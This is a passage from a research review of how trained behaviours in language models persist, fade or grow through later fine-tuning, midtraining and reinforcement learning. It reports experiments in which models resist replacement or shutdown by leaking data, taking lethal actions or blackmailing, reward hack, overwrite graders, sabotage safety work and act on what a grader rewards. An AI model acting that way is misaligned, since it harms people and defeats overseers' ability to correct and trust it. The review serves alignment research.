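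Real behaviours won't fade at a constant rate, and b depends on the learning rate and on how strongly the later data opposes the behaviour. For a behaviour tied to a rare trigger, b could be close to zero, so the order would hardly matter.

### The same data in a different order

De la Fuente and Conmy tested the effect of training order on Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights. They trained it on 9,963 responses in which Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, applied a philosophy of impermanence to various questions. A model that accepts impermanence should have less reason to resist being replaced. They had the model act as a company's email agent and discover that it might be replaced, then counted how often it tried to prevent its replacement by leaking company data or by taking an action that would kill an employee.

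The training worked, but it also lowered the model's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The researchers tried to restore the score by training on 2,956 of Qwen's own answers to generic prompts, either mixed in from the start or added afterwards.

| Training | GPQA score | Lethal action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | about 40–46% |
| Opus responses only | 48% | 5% |
| Opus responses and Qwen's answers, mixed | 69% | 5% |
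| Opus responses first, Qwen's answers afterwards | 71% | 35% or 48% |

Both orders restored the science score, but only the mixture kept the new behaviour. The paper gives two figures for lethal actions in the last row, apparently for the same run, and on either one most or all of the improvement was lost. The mixed result is an average over three seeds, while the last row comes from a separate, earlier run, so the order may not be the only difference. The gap is still far too large to be explained by chance. It is also worrying that so little data was enough to undo this much of the improvement, since a developer's later stages can be hundreds of times larger.

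In a second comparison, using GPT-4o, ordinary conversations left misbehaviour in coding contexts largely intact when mixed with insecure code, but removed nearly all of it when they came last. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary conversations at a 20% share, the model still gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time under a coding prompt. In a separate experiment, they trained GPT-4o on insecure code first and then on 10,000 conversations from the same source. Misaligned answers almost disappeared from the standard test, and the rate under the coding prompt was 0.41%.

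One possible explanation is that the two orders teach different things. In the mixture, the model can learn from the beginning to behave badly with code and well in conversation. When it trains on insecure code alone, nothing in the data teaches it to separate the two, so it becomes misaligned more generally, and the later conversations then undo the general change. However, Dubiński and colleagues didn't match the two experiments for size, and their conversations come from a dataset meant to teach helpful and harmless behaviour, so the later training was closer to a correction than to training on unrelated data.

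In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI's researchers also found that light fine-tuning easily reverses emergent misalignment. They limit this conclusion to emergent misalignment and advise developers to prioritise checking the data near the end of training, which makes sense if the last examples count for more than earlier ones. But Rao and colleagues found that superficial features of the training text can affect conclusions about whether misalignment is permanent. When they evened out those features and kept the meaning, they could again move models back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour.

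### Training on documents first

Developers may be able to protect a behaviour by preparing the model before fine-tuning. They usually use example conversations to teach a Model Spec, a document that sets out how they want the model to behave. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) adds an earlier stage in which the model trains on machine-written documents that discuss what the spec requires and why.

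Training a model on documents influences what it learns from later training on conversations. Li, Wichers and colleagues showed this with two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a list of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. They trained one copy on documents that attributed the preferences to a taste for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a taste for American things. They then trained both copies on the same conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the second endorsed more pro-American political positions.

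On the email-agent scenarios, midtraining followed by fine-tuning reduced Qwen3-32B's rate of harmful actions from 54% to 7%. Fine-tuning alone, on conversations that included reasoning, reduced it to 14%. The advantage from midtraining disappeared as the researchers increased the fine-tuning data towards 80,000 examples, but by then both rates were so close to zero that the test could hardly have shown a difference.

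Li, Wichers and colleagues measured these rates straight after fine-tuning. To see how well the effect lasts, de la Fuente and Conmy took two of the released Qwen3-32B models, one with midtraining and one without, and trained both on generic prompts with Qwen's own answers. They measured the loss as

share lost = (current rate − rate after alignment training) ÷ (original rate − rate after alignment training),

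where each rate is the frequency of harmful actions. At its worst point, the model without midtraining had lost 88% of the effect, compared with 39% for the midtrained model. If alignment training had cut harmful actions from 40% to 10%, for example, these losses would bring the rate back up to about 36% and 22%.

The science scores of both models recovered during the same training. This fits the idea that a model's own answers pull it back towards its earlier state, undoing both the good and bad effects of fine-tuning.

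The 88% and 39% figures come from one run each, and the worst point on a noisy curve exaggerates the typical loss. The midtrained model also received more total training on the spec's ideas. The effect of a larger dose of any kind might have lasted longer, so the comparison doesn't show that documents are better than extra conversations.

Documents may be different, because they resemble pretraining text. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites work by Ji and colleagues, who found that further fine-tuning quickly erased behaviours from earlier fine-tuning, while behaviours from pretraining were far more robust. Midtraining might give a behaviour some of that robustness, but it uses far less text than pretraining, so we can't assume it gives all of it.

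Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found strong persistence and a serious weakness. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading runs. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a fairness charter, and others on documents about dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. The largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, received 190 million tokens of this midtraining, then 100 million tokens of Olmo 3's instruction data, and finally learned the task from 8,192 assignments in which both principles favoured the same crew.

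The researchers then tested cases where the principles conflicted. The model midtrained on the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the model midtrained on profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. Both had received the same instruction data and assignments, so the difference must have come from the midtraining documents, and it persisted through 100 million tokens of mostly unrelated training.

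A small amount of contrary evidence removed most of the effect. When the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 assignments (2%) with cases that favoured profit, charter-following fell from 90% to 13%. The reverse change reduced the other model's preference for the cheapest crew by less, from 92% to 46%. The researchers ran most settings with only one seed, but they saw the same sensitivity across model sizes and amounts of midtraining.

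This result is less surprising given that the ambiguous assignments provided no evidence about which principle to follow. The 164 contrary cases were the only such evidence in the final stage. A developer who wants to know whether the effects of midtraining will last should therefore look for later examples that contradict it. These may be rare and hard to spot, but they are much more informative than the total amount of later data.

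### After a full-sized post-training run

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effect survives a much larger amount of later training. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. For one model, about 1% of the text was machine-written documents about AI systems that behave well when the stakes are high. For another, the added documents described AI systems that misbehave. In the test, each model chose between an aligned and a misaligned action in a short scenario. Before post-training, the ordinary model, which had no added documents, chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the positive documents.

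All the models then went through the same post-training, with two passes over 2.15 million conversations from Olmo 3's data and then preference tuning on 270,000 pairs. Afterwards, under a system prompt describing the assistant as helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model trained on positive documents did so 9% of the time. The prompts differed from those in the first test, so we can't calculate exactly how much of the effect was lost, but a large part of it clearly survived.

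The negative documents had a weaker effect, raising the misalignment rate from 45% to 51% before post-training. After post-training, the model trained on them was less misaligned than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. If so, a small run could show an effect in the opposite direction from the one that appears after later training.

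Adding the positive documents only at the end of base-model training worked almost as well as adding them throughout. When the team added 500 million tokens of them in the last 1% of base-model training, the misalignment rate after post-training was 15.2%. Spreading about ten times as many tokens across all of pretraining and midtraining gave 13.2%. It seems to matter that the documents come before post-training, but there may be little benefit in adding them any earlier than that.

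Two features of this experiment made the effect more likely to survive post-training. First, the safety data in post-training mostly concerned toxic or dangerous requests, while the test measured deception, power-seeking and similar behaviour, so little of the later data bore directly on the test. Second, the team had generated the documents from the main test questions. The effect also appeared on questions from a separate textbook, at least before post-training, but these had the same two-choice format.

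OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a harder test. Korbak and colleagues started with three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 of the positive documents (about 340 million tokens), trained another on the same number of negative documents, and omitted this stage for the third. They then gave all three reasoning training, which consisted of SFT followed by RL on mathematics, code and question answering.

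On the multiple-choice scenarios, the three models still ranked in the expected order. The model midtrained on positive documents, about well-behaved AI, did best, and the one midtrained on negative documents, about misbehaving AI, did worst. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. On most of the seven conversational tests, the two midtrained models scored similarly, and on all seven both did at least as well as the third model. On a benchmark of concern for human welfare, the model midtrained on negative documents did better than the one midtrained on positive documents. In the agentic tests, which gave models chances to break rules secretly or cheat on impossible coding problems, the three models' average scores didn't differ significantly.

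The OpenAI team suggests that both kinds of document may simply have made alignment a more prominent topic for the model, which could have helped it learn good behaviour during RL. Alignment improved during RL in nearly all the conversational tests, although the training problems weren't about safety. In the tests least similar to the documents, that improvement outweighed any effect of the midtraining.

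Equal final scores on the agentic test could mean either that reasoning training erased a difference or that stories about AI never affected how the model acts when it uses tools, so they are limited evidence of wash-out. The remaining gap on the multiple-choice scenarios suggests that at least some of the problem was poor generalisation. The team also notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few, and that other kinds of document might work better. Anthropic, by contrast, has reported that the effects of training on documents about its constitution persisted through RL.

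The OpenAI team also left safety training out of the pipeline because it could have strengthened or obscured the effect of the documents. The experiment therefore shows what reasoning training does by itself. A commercial model also receives safety training, which might preserve a desirable behaviour or suppress an undesirable one.

### What reinforcement learning changed in Gemini

Evidence from commercial models suggests that later RL can leave earlier behaviour largely unchanged. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only the SFT stage, then compared them with the production versions, which had also been through all the later stages.

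The scores were very similar across tests of ethical dilemmas, unsafe answers, unnecessary refusals and cheating on a programming task, as well as answers to 50,000 prompts from real users. The team concluded that pretraining and SFT together cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties. It had not expected this, and now sees SFT as a good place to intervene.

This is evidence that SFT experiments, including small ones, are relevant, because a behaviour present after SFT can reach the finished product. But the team doesn't extend the claim to other model families and warns that it may not hold for future versions of Gemini. One reader of the post suggested that Gemini's safety RL might be weak, and that the tests might miss the properties RL does affect. Another pointed out that the comparison doesn't separate the effect of SFT from that of pretraining.

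The finding also concerns behaviour taught by a complete SFT mixture. The same team's filtering study showed that thousands of responses can each contribute a little to one trait. Such a trait may be much harder to wash out than one learned from a few hundred examples. A developer can't conclude from the Gemini finding that the effect of a small, isolated group of SFT examples would survive the same RL.

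RL does not always preserve the effects of earlier training either. When Baines and colleagues used SFT to teach a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model the dispatching task, midtraining on charter documents raised the rate at which it followed the charter by 34%. With RL and no written reasoning, the increase was only 8%, and both the midtrained model and the control mostly chose the cheapest crew. A version that reasoned in writing had a smaller preference for the charter but kept most of it through 256 steps of RL. The effect of RL seems to depend on what it rewards and on how the model reaches its answers, so "survives RL" is too broad a description of any of these results.

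### What remains after the behaviour disappears

A model can retain information about a behaviour it no longer shows. The GLM model that abandoned the charter after 164 contrary examples still recited and endorsed it in conversation about as often as the model that kept following it. In some of their written reasoning, the Gemma models quoted the charter word for word before choosing the cheapest crew. Asking a model what it values is therefore a poor way to find out whether a trained behaviour has survived.

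In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tracked a trait in both a model's answers and its activations. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to name the owl whenever a question asked for an animal, then had it write 30,000 number sequences. They removed every output that contained words and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. That copy wrote the sequences for the next one, and so on for ten generations.

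The first model named an owl in every answer. The rate fell to 0.556 in the first generation and 0.211 in the tenth, averaged over three chains. More than half of the total drop came in the first step, where the training data changed from text about owls to numbers. After that, the rate in each generation was about 86% of the previous one at first and about 93% later.

Each generation started from a fresh copy of the original model and trained on data that carried the trait, so no model had to retain the trait through unrelated training. The study therefore measures how much of a trait survives repeated copying rather than wash-out in the strict sense. This matters to developers who train new models on the outputs of old ones. The researchers chose two of the three chains because a large share of their number sequences passed the filter, so the average may be higher than it would be for a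 typical model.

The internal measurements apply more directly to wash-out. Vo and colleagues measured how far each model's activations had moved from the original model's in the direction associated with the owl training. By the tenth generation, this shift was still about 57% of the first model's, although the behaviour had fallen to 21%. Without the default system prompt, the tenth-generation models never named an owl, but the shift stayed positive for every question. The researchers also added the difference between each tenth-generation model and the original to the original's activations. At the strongest setting they report, and without the system prompt, the original model then named owls in about 19% of its answers, averaged over the three chains.

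A test result of zero after later training can mean that the behaviour now appears only in a context the test doesn't include. The 0.41% of misaligned answers that remained in GPT-4o under a coding prompt are a weak example. To tell whether the behaviour is erased or hidden, researchers should at least test the model with prompts that resemble the original training data.

### What helps a behaviour last

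Some researchers deliberately build misbehaving models to test safety methods on. They need the misbehaviour to last, because if almost any training would remove it, removing it proves little about the method being tested. One group gave 8-billion-parameter Llama models 15 triggered behaviours, such as insulting the user or mentioning cats, and then trained the models to answer ordinary questions in the style of a pirate.

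Behaviours trained into all the weights lasted longer than those trained into adapters, and higher-rank adapters came closer to full-weight training. Behaviours were least durable when the later training continued in the same adapter. Training on the behaviour for longer didn't help beyond a certain point, and larger models were not reliably more robust. With the group's more durable recipes, pirate training reduced the bad behaviour by only about 25% before it lowered mathematics scores by 10%.

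In de la Fuente and Conmy's experiments, behaviours trained into an adapter survived later training about as well as those trained into the full weights, so the advantage of full-weight training may not be general. Their impermanence training also changed the model's conduct broadly, whereas the Llama behaviours depended on triggers. But they too found that continuing to train the same adapter erased more than training a new adapter or updating all the weights. This happens because a reused adapter holds the behaviour in the same small set of weights that the later training changes, whereas a new adapter leaves the old adapter's changes in place and has to learn to cancel them. Outside researchers who simulate a developer's later stages by continuing to train the same adapter will probably overestimate wash-out.

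The other data in the first stage also affects whether a behaviour lasts. De la Fuente and Conmy found that a behaviour survived later training better when they had mixed the model's own answers to unrelated prompts into the original data. The group that worked with the Llama models found that later training removed the bad behaviour more easily when the original data also showed the model behaving normally whenever a prompt contained a password. The researchers' best guess is that those examples kept the normal behaviour readily available to the model. Added examples may therefore make a behaviour last longer if they are unrelated to it, but make it easier to remove if they show its direct opposite.

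The training method might also affect whether the effect survives later training. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) devoted 5% of an RL run at OpenAI to rewarding traits such as honesty and caution. When they later fine-tuned the model on inaccurate or unsafe medical answers, a harder test than fine-tuning on unrelated data, its alignment scores fell less than a baseline model's. The researchers say further work is needed to isolate the cause, which could be RL itself, the particular traits, or the breadth of situations in the data.

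A behaviour survives later training most reliably when that training keeps demonstrating it. In a second experiment, Baines and colleagues midtrained models on an invented version of Python with eight unusual rules, then fine-tuned them on up to 1,024 examples that used only four. As fine-tuning went on, the models followed those four rules more often and the other four less often. For rules that fine-tuning left out, midtraining on the shipping charter raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance from 19% to 53%, but the model followed the demonstrated rules almost perfectly with or without midtraining.

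A behaviour is therefore more likely to survive if the model was prepared for it before fine-tuning, later data repeats it to some extent and no examples contradict it. Its survival is also easier to detect on tests that resemble the original training. A typical API run provides little of this support, since it teaches the behaviour by SFT alone, with no documents beforehand and nothing afterwards to maintain it. If a developer trained on the same file and then continued with unrelated data, the effect in the API model would usually be closer to an upper limit on the effect in the developer's model than to a prediction of it.

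## What more data on the same behaviour does

The remaining way to scale up is to train on more of the target examples. In small runs, effects usually grow with dose and then level off. Developers have published a few experiments at much larger doses. Effects often grew in those experiments too, but the content of the examples tended to matter more than the amount.

### Training Claude not to blackmail

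In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to fix this. Each test is a honeypot, a scenario that gives the model a goal and an unethical way to reach it. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

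The team first had Claude generate tens of thousands of new honeypots that closely resembled the tests. It kept about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which the assistant didn't misbehave. Fine-tuning on these lowered the misconduct rate only to 15%.

The team then kept the same kind of scenario and changed the responses. It generated the new ones with extra instructions in the system prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and to leave final decisions to people, and removed these instructions before training. The new responses reasoned about the ethics of the situation, where many of the old ones had simply passed over the unethical option. The best version cut misconduct to about 3%. The team repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in every dataset and got similar results, so dataset size didn't explain the improvement.

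In another dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. For example, a security engineer for a power grid asks how much of the network an automated defence should be able to cut off without human approval. Claude declines to pick a number and works through the trade-offs. Training on three million tokens of these conversations reduced misconduct on the honeypots to about 1%.

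| Training data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Honeypots, ordinary good responses | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, responses with ethical reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
| Honeypots, responses with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Only the two rows for honeypots with ethical reasoning show the effect of dose, because they use the same type of data. Roughly tripling the tokens removed about two-thirds of the remaining misconduct, so the effect was still growing at 85 million tokens. But two rounded figures aren't enough to determine the shape of the curve, and a rate near 1% leaves little room to measure further improvement.

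On a broader audit, an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, the model trained on 3 million tokens of advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, ahead of the models trained on 30 and 85 million tokens of honeypots. Anthropic's released models fit this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on synthetic honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Those two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled comparison is better evidence.

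A dose-response curve can be misleading if the test is too similar to the training data. More honeypot data kept improving the honeypot score, but a researcher who looked only at that score would have overestimated how much the model's general conduct had improved.

### Why 3 million tokens matched 85 million

The ordinary honeypot responses may have given the model very little to learn. They were the model's own responses with the bad ones filtered out. Suppose a model behaves well with probability P in some scenario and trains only on its own good responses. Unless it memorises their wording, the most that training can reduce its average loss per response is

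−ln P.

With P = 0.78, this is about 0.25. The transcripts averaged about 3,000 tokens, so the signal was small compared with the amount of text. Responses written under extra instructions, or rewritten afterwards, differ from the model's usual ones throughout, so the model can learn more from each one. Kutasov and colleagues don't make this argument, and the 0.25 figure assumes the training scenarios tempted the model about as often as the tests did.

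Experiments on the advice data also show that most of the benefit depended on how well the responses applied Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude compared each conversation with the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the response to match it better. Without this step, the misconduct rate was 19%, barely below the original 22%, so asking for advice on dilemmas did little by itself. Without an earlier step that improved the prompts, the rate was 2%.

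Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* presents a similar view, based on training Gemini 3 Flash on desirable traits. It recommends that anyone with a limited budget save the best model for critiquing and rewriting the data, although the steps weren't tested separately.

Variety probably helped too. A model can fit the honeypot data by learning a habit that applies only to honeypots. Answers to a question about a power grid and a question about a copyright dispute have little in common except the way the assistant reasons, so that reasoning is the easiest thing for the model to learn from both.

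The 28-fold difference in dose needs careful interpretation because both datasets brought misconduct close to zero, and a harder test might have shown a difference between them. Kutasov and colleagues also report the advice data at only one size, so we don't know how its effect changes with dose. The comparison does show that a token count means little without a description of the data.

It also narrows the gap between developers and outsiders. If the conversation that Kutasov and colleagues print in full is typical in length, 3 million tokens is about 3,000 conversations, which an outside researcher could easily train on. Some developer interventions that matter are small, and for those the difference in dose may be much less of a problem than the difference in data quality.

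### Scaling up documents

Synthetic document training takes far more text. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on machine-written documents, then on a small set of ordinary chat transcripts so it could hold a conversation. Fourteen million tokens of stories about well-behaved AI already reduced misconduct. A varied corpus of more than 300 million tokens, mostly about the constitution, cut the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. A large corpus with more emphasis on positive stories cut it from 65% to 19%.

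The blackmail rate kept falling as the corpus grew to 350 million tokens, the largest size tested. But the smaller corpora weren't random samples of the larger ones, so differences in content may account for part of the trend. Content clearly had its own effect, since blackmail and other misconduct fell by a further factor of 1.3 to 3 when the team added about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) in which AI characters handle difficult conversations calmly.

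These corpora were about a hundred times larger than the advice dataset, and more misconduct remained after training on them. But the models started from a higher rate on a different set of tests, and the documents' effect had to come through generic chat data that taught no particular values, so the comparison doesn't show that documents are a hundred times less efficient.

In an earlier Anthropic study, the curve flattened much sooner. For *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues further trained pretrained models on two sets of documents about reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the developers didn't intend. One set (149.9 million tokens) described a Claude that always does this, and the other (92.3 million tokens) described a Claude that never does. The documents discussed the behaviour without demonstrating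 it.

The effects were modest but in the expected directions. In a small Claude Haiku model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.1% to 7.2% after training on the first set and fell to 2.9% after the second. The first set also made the model reason about how to maximise its reward in 4.5% of answers, up from 0.1%.

Hu and colleagues tested copies of the models saved during training. Changes appeared at the first checkpoint, after about 15 million tokens, and most of the change came within the first 59 million. In the run on documents that described reward hacking, the effect peaked at 59 million tokens, about 40% of the way through the first of three passes over the documents. The rest of the training, nearly nine-tenths of the total, brought no further increase. They suspect that the learning-rate schedule contributed to the peak.

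The two Anthropic studies' results may differ because their documents contained different amounts of information to learn. Hu and colleagues built one corpus from four claims and the other from seven. A model can learn a few claims quickly, and further documents mostly repeat them. The constitution is long and covers many kinds of situation, so new documents could keep adding information. No experiment has tested this explanation directly, for instance by varying the number of claims at a fixed number of tokens.

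More text doesn't always help, even when the subject is complicated. Baines and colleagues varied the midtraining dose from 1 million to 1 billion tokens in their invented shipping world. Changing which principle the later task examples favoured affected the models' choices more than even large changes in dose. At doses from 190 million to 1 billion tokens, a model became much less willing to follow the charter as the price of following it rose if 2% of the later examples favoured profit. A 4-billion-parameter Gemma model didn't respond to midtraining at any dose they tried, up to 50 million tokens.

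They also replaced every document that demonstrated two of the charter's rules with descriptions totalling the same number of tokens. The models then followed those two rules less often. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from demonstrations inside the documents, which is a problem for developers who hope to use documents to teach conduct they can't demonstrate.

### Why Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about RL

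Anthropic and OpenAI reached different conclusions about whether the effects of training on documents survive RL. At Anthropic, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Haiku-class model. One received only generic SFT. The other three first trained on documents about the constitution, then received either generic SFT, SFT on harmless behaviour, or SFT on questions about the model's values. All four then went through RL aimed at harmlessness. The three trained on documents started RL with better scores and kept their advantage. OpenAI found that the effect of its documents mostly disappeared after reasoning training, except on questions close to the documents.

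| | Kutasov and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Discussions of Claude's constitution, and stories | Fictional scenarios in which an AI acts well or badly |
| Tokens | Over 300 million in the largest corpora | About 340 million |
| Model | Haiku class | About the size of o4-mini |
| SFT afterwards | Generic, or focused on harmlessness or values | Reasoning |
| RL afterwards | Harmlessness | Mathematics, code and question answering |
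| Tests | Honeypots, questions about the constitution, automated audit | Multiple-choice scenarios, chat tests, tests with tools |

The amounts of text are similar, so the content of the RL seems a likelier explanation than dose. Anthropic's RL rewarded much the same conduct that its documents described, so each could reinforce the other, whereas OpenAI's documents had no such reinforcement. Anthropic's version without documents went through the same RL and did worse. This shows that documents add something to safety training, but not that their effect survives training on unrelated tasks.

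Anthropic's documents were also largely about Claude, the assistant the model was going to become, while OpenAI's were about fictional systems with names such as Astra. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in a test scenario had a name other than Claude, so good behaviour can be tied to a particular character. What a model learns about AI systems in general might therefore not transfer fully to the assistant. Transfer was incomplete even with Anthropic's approach, since models gave different answers about "what Claude thinks" and "what you think".

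Both companies tested versions of the same blackmail scenario, and their results conflict less there. On OpenAI's version, the model trained on positive documents behaved better than the one trained on negative documents, and both behaved substantially better than the model trained on neither. One scenario can't show that OpenAI's documents worked in general, but this result suggests that some of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests.

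No experiment has separated these explanations. A direct comparison would train the same model on each kind of document, follow each with both kinds of RL, and use the same tests throughout. Neither company has reported how the number of documents changes how well the effects of document training survive RL, so we can't tell whether the effects in OpenAI's experiment would have lasted longer with ten times as much text. OpenAI also notes that document training might make models better at recognising tests, which would look the same as better behaviour.

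Hu and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of later training, because they trained the same Haiku models further in several ways. After RL that rewarded only the format of answers, the documents still had clear effects. More realistic post-training eliminated the worst behaviour, including attempts to overwrite the code that graded the model's answers. A slight increase in deceptive reasoning, from 0.1% to 1.5%, remained after one version of RL.

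Milder effects sometimes lasted. Models trained on the documents against reward hacking still reward hacked less after RL for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, but SFT removed that difference. The researchers think SFT erases more because it trains the model on responses from outside the model, whereas RL trains it on its own. They expect that running SFT and RL in sequence, as developers do, would remove more than either alone.

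### When a habit spreads too far

A model can also learn something unintended from a larger dataset. Google DeepMind wanted Gemini 3 Flash to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. Each training example was reasonable by itself, but the model began asking for clarification all the time, even in reply to "What is 1+1?".

This happened because the examples all followed the pattern "if the request is unclear, ask". Without enough clear requests in the data, a model that always asks fits the examples just as well. Training on more of the same examples can't correct this and will probably strengthen it. In this case, diluting the data with examples of clear requests and direct answers would make the trained behaviour more accurate.

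The team now looks for overused patterns before training. A language model reads batches of transcripts and lists recurring features, then a second pass counts how often each one appears. In one experiment, after the researchers removed training examples that began by validating the user's emotions, the share of the model's answers that began this way fell from 26% to 20%. The score on a test of whether the model endorses a user's delusions stayed about the same. The desired trait and the unwanted habit came from the same data, but the main test detected only the desired trait.

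Knowledge and behaviour can also change at different points. The team's early midtrained models could list the traits they were supposed to have but didn't reliably show them in conversation. Midtraining improved behaviour on most of the tests only after weeks of work and better documents.

### How reinforcement learning amplifies a tendency

SFT has a natural limit that RL lacks. After SFT, a model uses a phrase about as often as it appears in the examples, at least on similar prompts. In RL, a phrase that earns slightly higher scores becomes more common in the model's next batch of answers, where it earns higher scores again.

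In a simplified version, each step multiplies the odds of the behaviour by a constant factor g:

odds after t steps = initial odds × gᵗ.

With g = 1.01, chosen only for illustration, a behaviour that starts in one answer in 1,000 would reach 13% of answers after 500 steps and 95% after 1,000. Real growth is less regular, because a rare behaviour may not appear in most batches and some recipes penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point. But the calculation shows how a preference too small to notice after a short run could appear in most answers after a long one.

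*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, November 2025) describes a prominent example of a narrow tendency becoming a broad one. According to a summary by Jagadeesh and colleagues, models first learned facts about reward hacks, then trained with RL in exploitable environments and reliably learned to exploit them. At about the same point in training, they began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety work.

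The facts a model learns before RL matter because RL can reward only what the model tries. Hu and colleagues saw this on a smaller scale. After SFT for helpfulness, all the models they had trained on their documents reasoned very little about reward, so a test at that point would have found almost no difference between them. They then ran RL with a grader that accepted both honest solutions and hacks. All the models hacked more, but those trained on documents describing Claude as a reward hacker reasoned about reward far more often than the others.

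Even a large dose of documents may fail to prevent reward hacking from leading to broader misalignment. MacDiarmid and colleagues reduced this effect by changing the training prompts to make reward hacking appear acceptable. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried to get the same protection from about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The documents did not stop a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from becoming broadly misaligned after it learned to reward hack. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their own methods to stop a model from learning to hack environments that encourage it.

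More RL can also strengthen a tendency that nobody set out to train. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied several checkpoints from an RL run on OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They examined how much the model's behaviour depended on what it believed its grader (whatever scores its answers) would reward.

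They made two copies of each checkpoint. One copy trained on documents in which the grader rewards a certain coding style and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other copy trained on documents with the preferences reversed. The measure was

grader gap = rate of the style when the grader wants it − rate when the grader wants the opposite.

The gap tended to grow from the early checkpoints to the late ones, while the model's sensitivity to the other authorities changed much less. The same thing happened with honesty. In one test, the model could complete a task only by breaking a promise not to use a certain tool. Its beliefs about the grader had little effect on the early checkpoint's behaviour but a large effect on the late one's.

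This is a dose-response curve for RL itself, though it comes from a single run. The early checkpoint would have been a poor predictor of the late one. The result is also a problem for anyone who relies on safety tests, since a model that does what it thinks a grader wants may do well on a test and behave differently when it believes nobody is grading it.

### Amplifying good behaviour

The same mechanism can also have useful effects. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested how far their training on beneficial traits spread by comparing the model whose RL data included 5% trait conversations with one that had the same amount of RL on standard data alone.

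The model with the trait data did better on 44 of 53 tests, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three of the declines. On the 16 tests that used data from real ChatGPT traffic, the average gain was 3.6 points, which may be the better guide to what users would notice.

Narrower data also produced broad effects. When the 5% consisted only of health conversations, the model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On impossible coding problems, where a model can pass only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

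In the most useful control, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same 5% of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead of the traits. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the model rewarded for the traits improved significantly on seven. Both runs used the same number of examples in the same proportion, so the difference came from what the reward favoured. This RL result parallels Anthropic's finding that the prompts mattered less than the responses.

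Some of the improvement came with more refusals. The trait model refused or partly refused 23.9% of the prompts in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the comparison model. In everyday chat the rate rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. On prompts that both models answered, the trait model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, so refusals can't explain most of the effect.

The experiment shows that a developer can change a model's conduct broadly with a small part of an RL run. An outside researcher who fine-tunes with SFT alone couldn't see this kind of growth. The trait data made up 5% of the mix in every version, so the experiment doesn't show how the effect depends on that share.

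### The goblins in GPT-5

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a small reward signal grew into a visible habit in its released GPT-5 models, which kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. This caused little concern at that stage because occasional mentions were harmless. Use of both words rose again with GPT-5.4.

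Most of the goblin mentions came from ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which instructed the model to be playful and enthusiastic. That setting accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere.

The cause was a reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage this personality. In 76.2% of the datasets its researchers checked, the reward tended to be higher for answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than for answers to the same problem without those words. OpenAI had unintentionally rewarded creature metaphors as part of a playful style.

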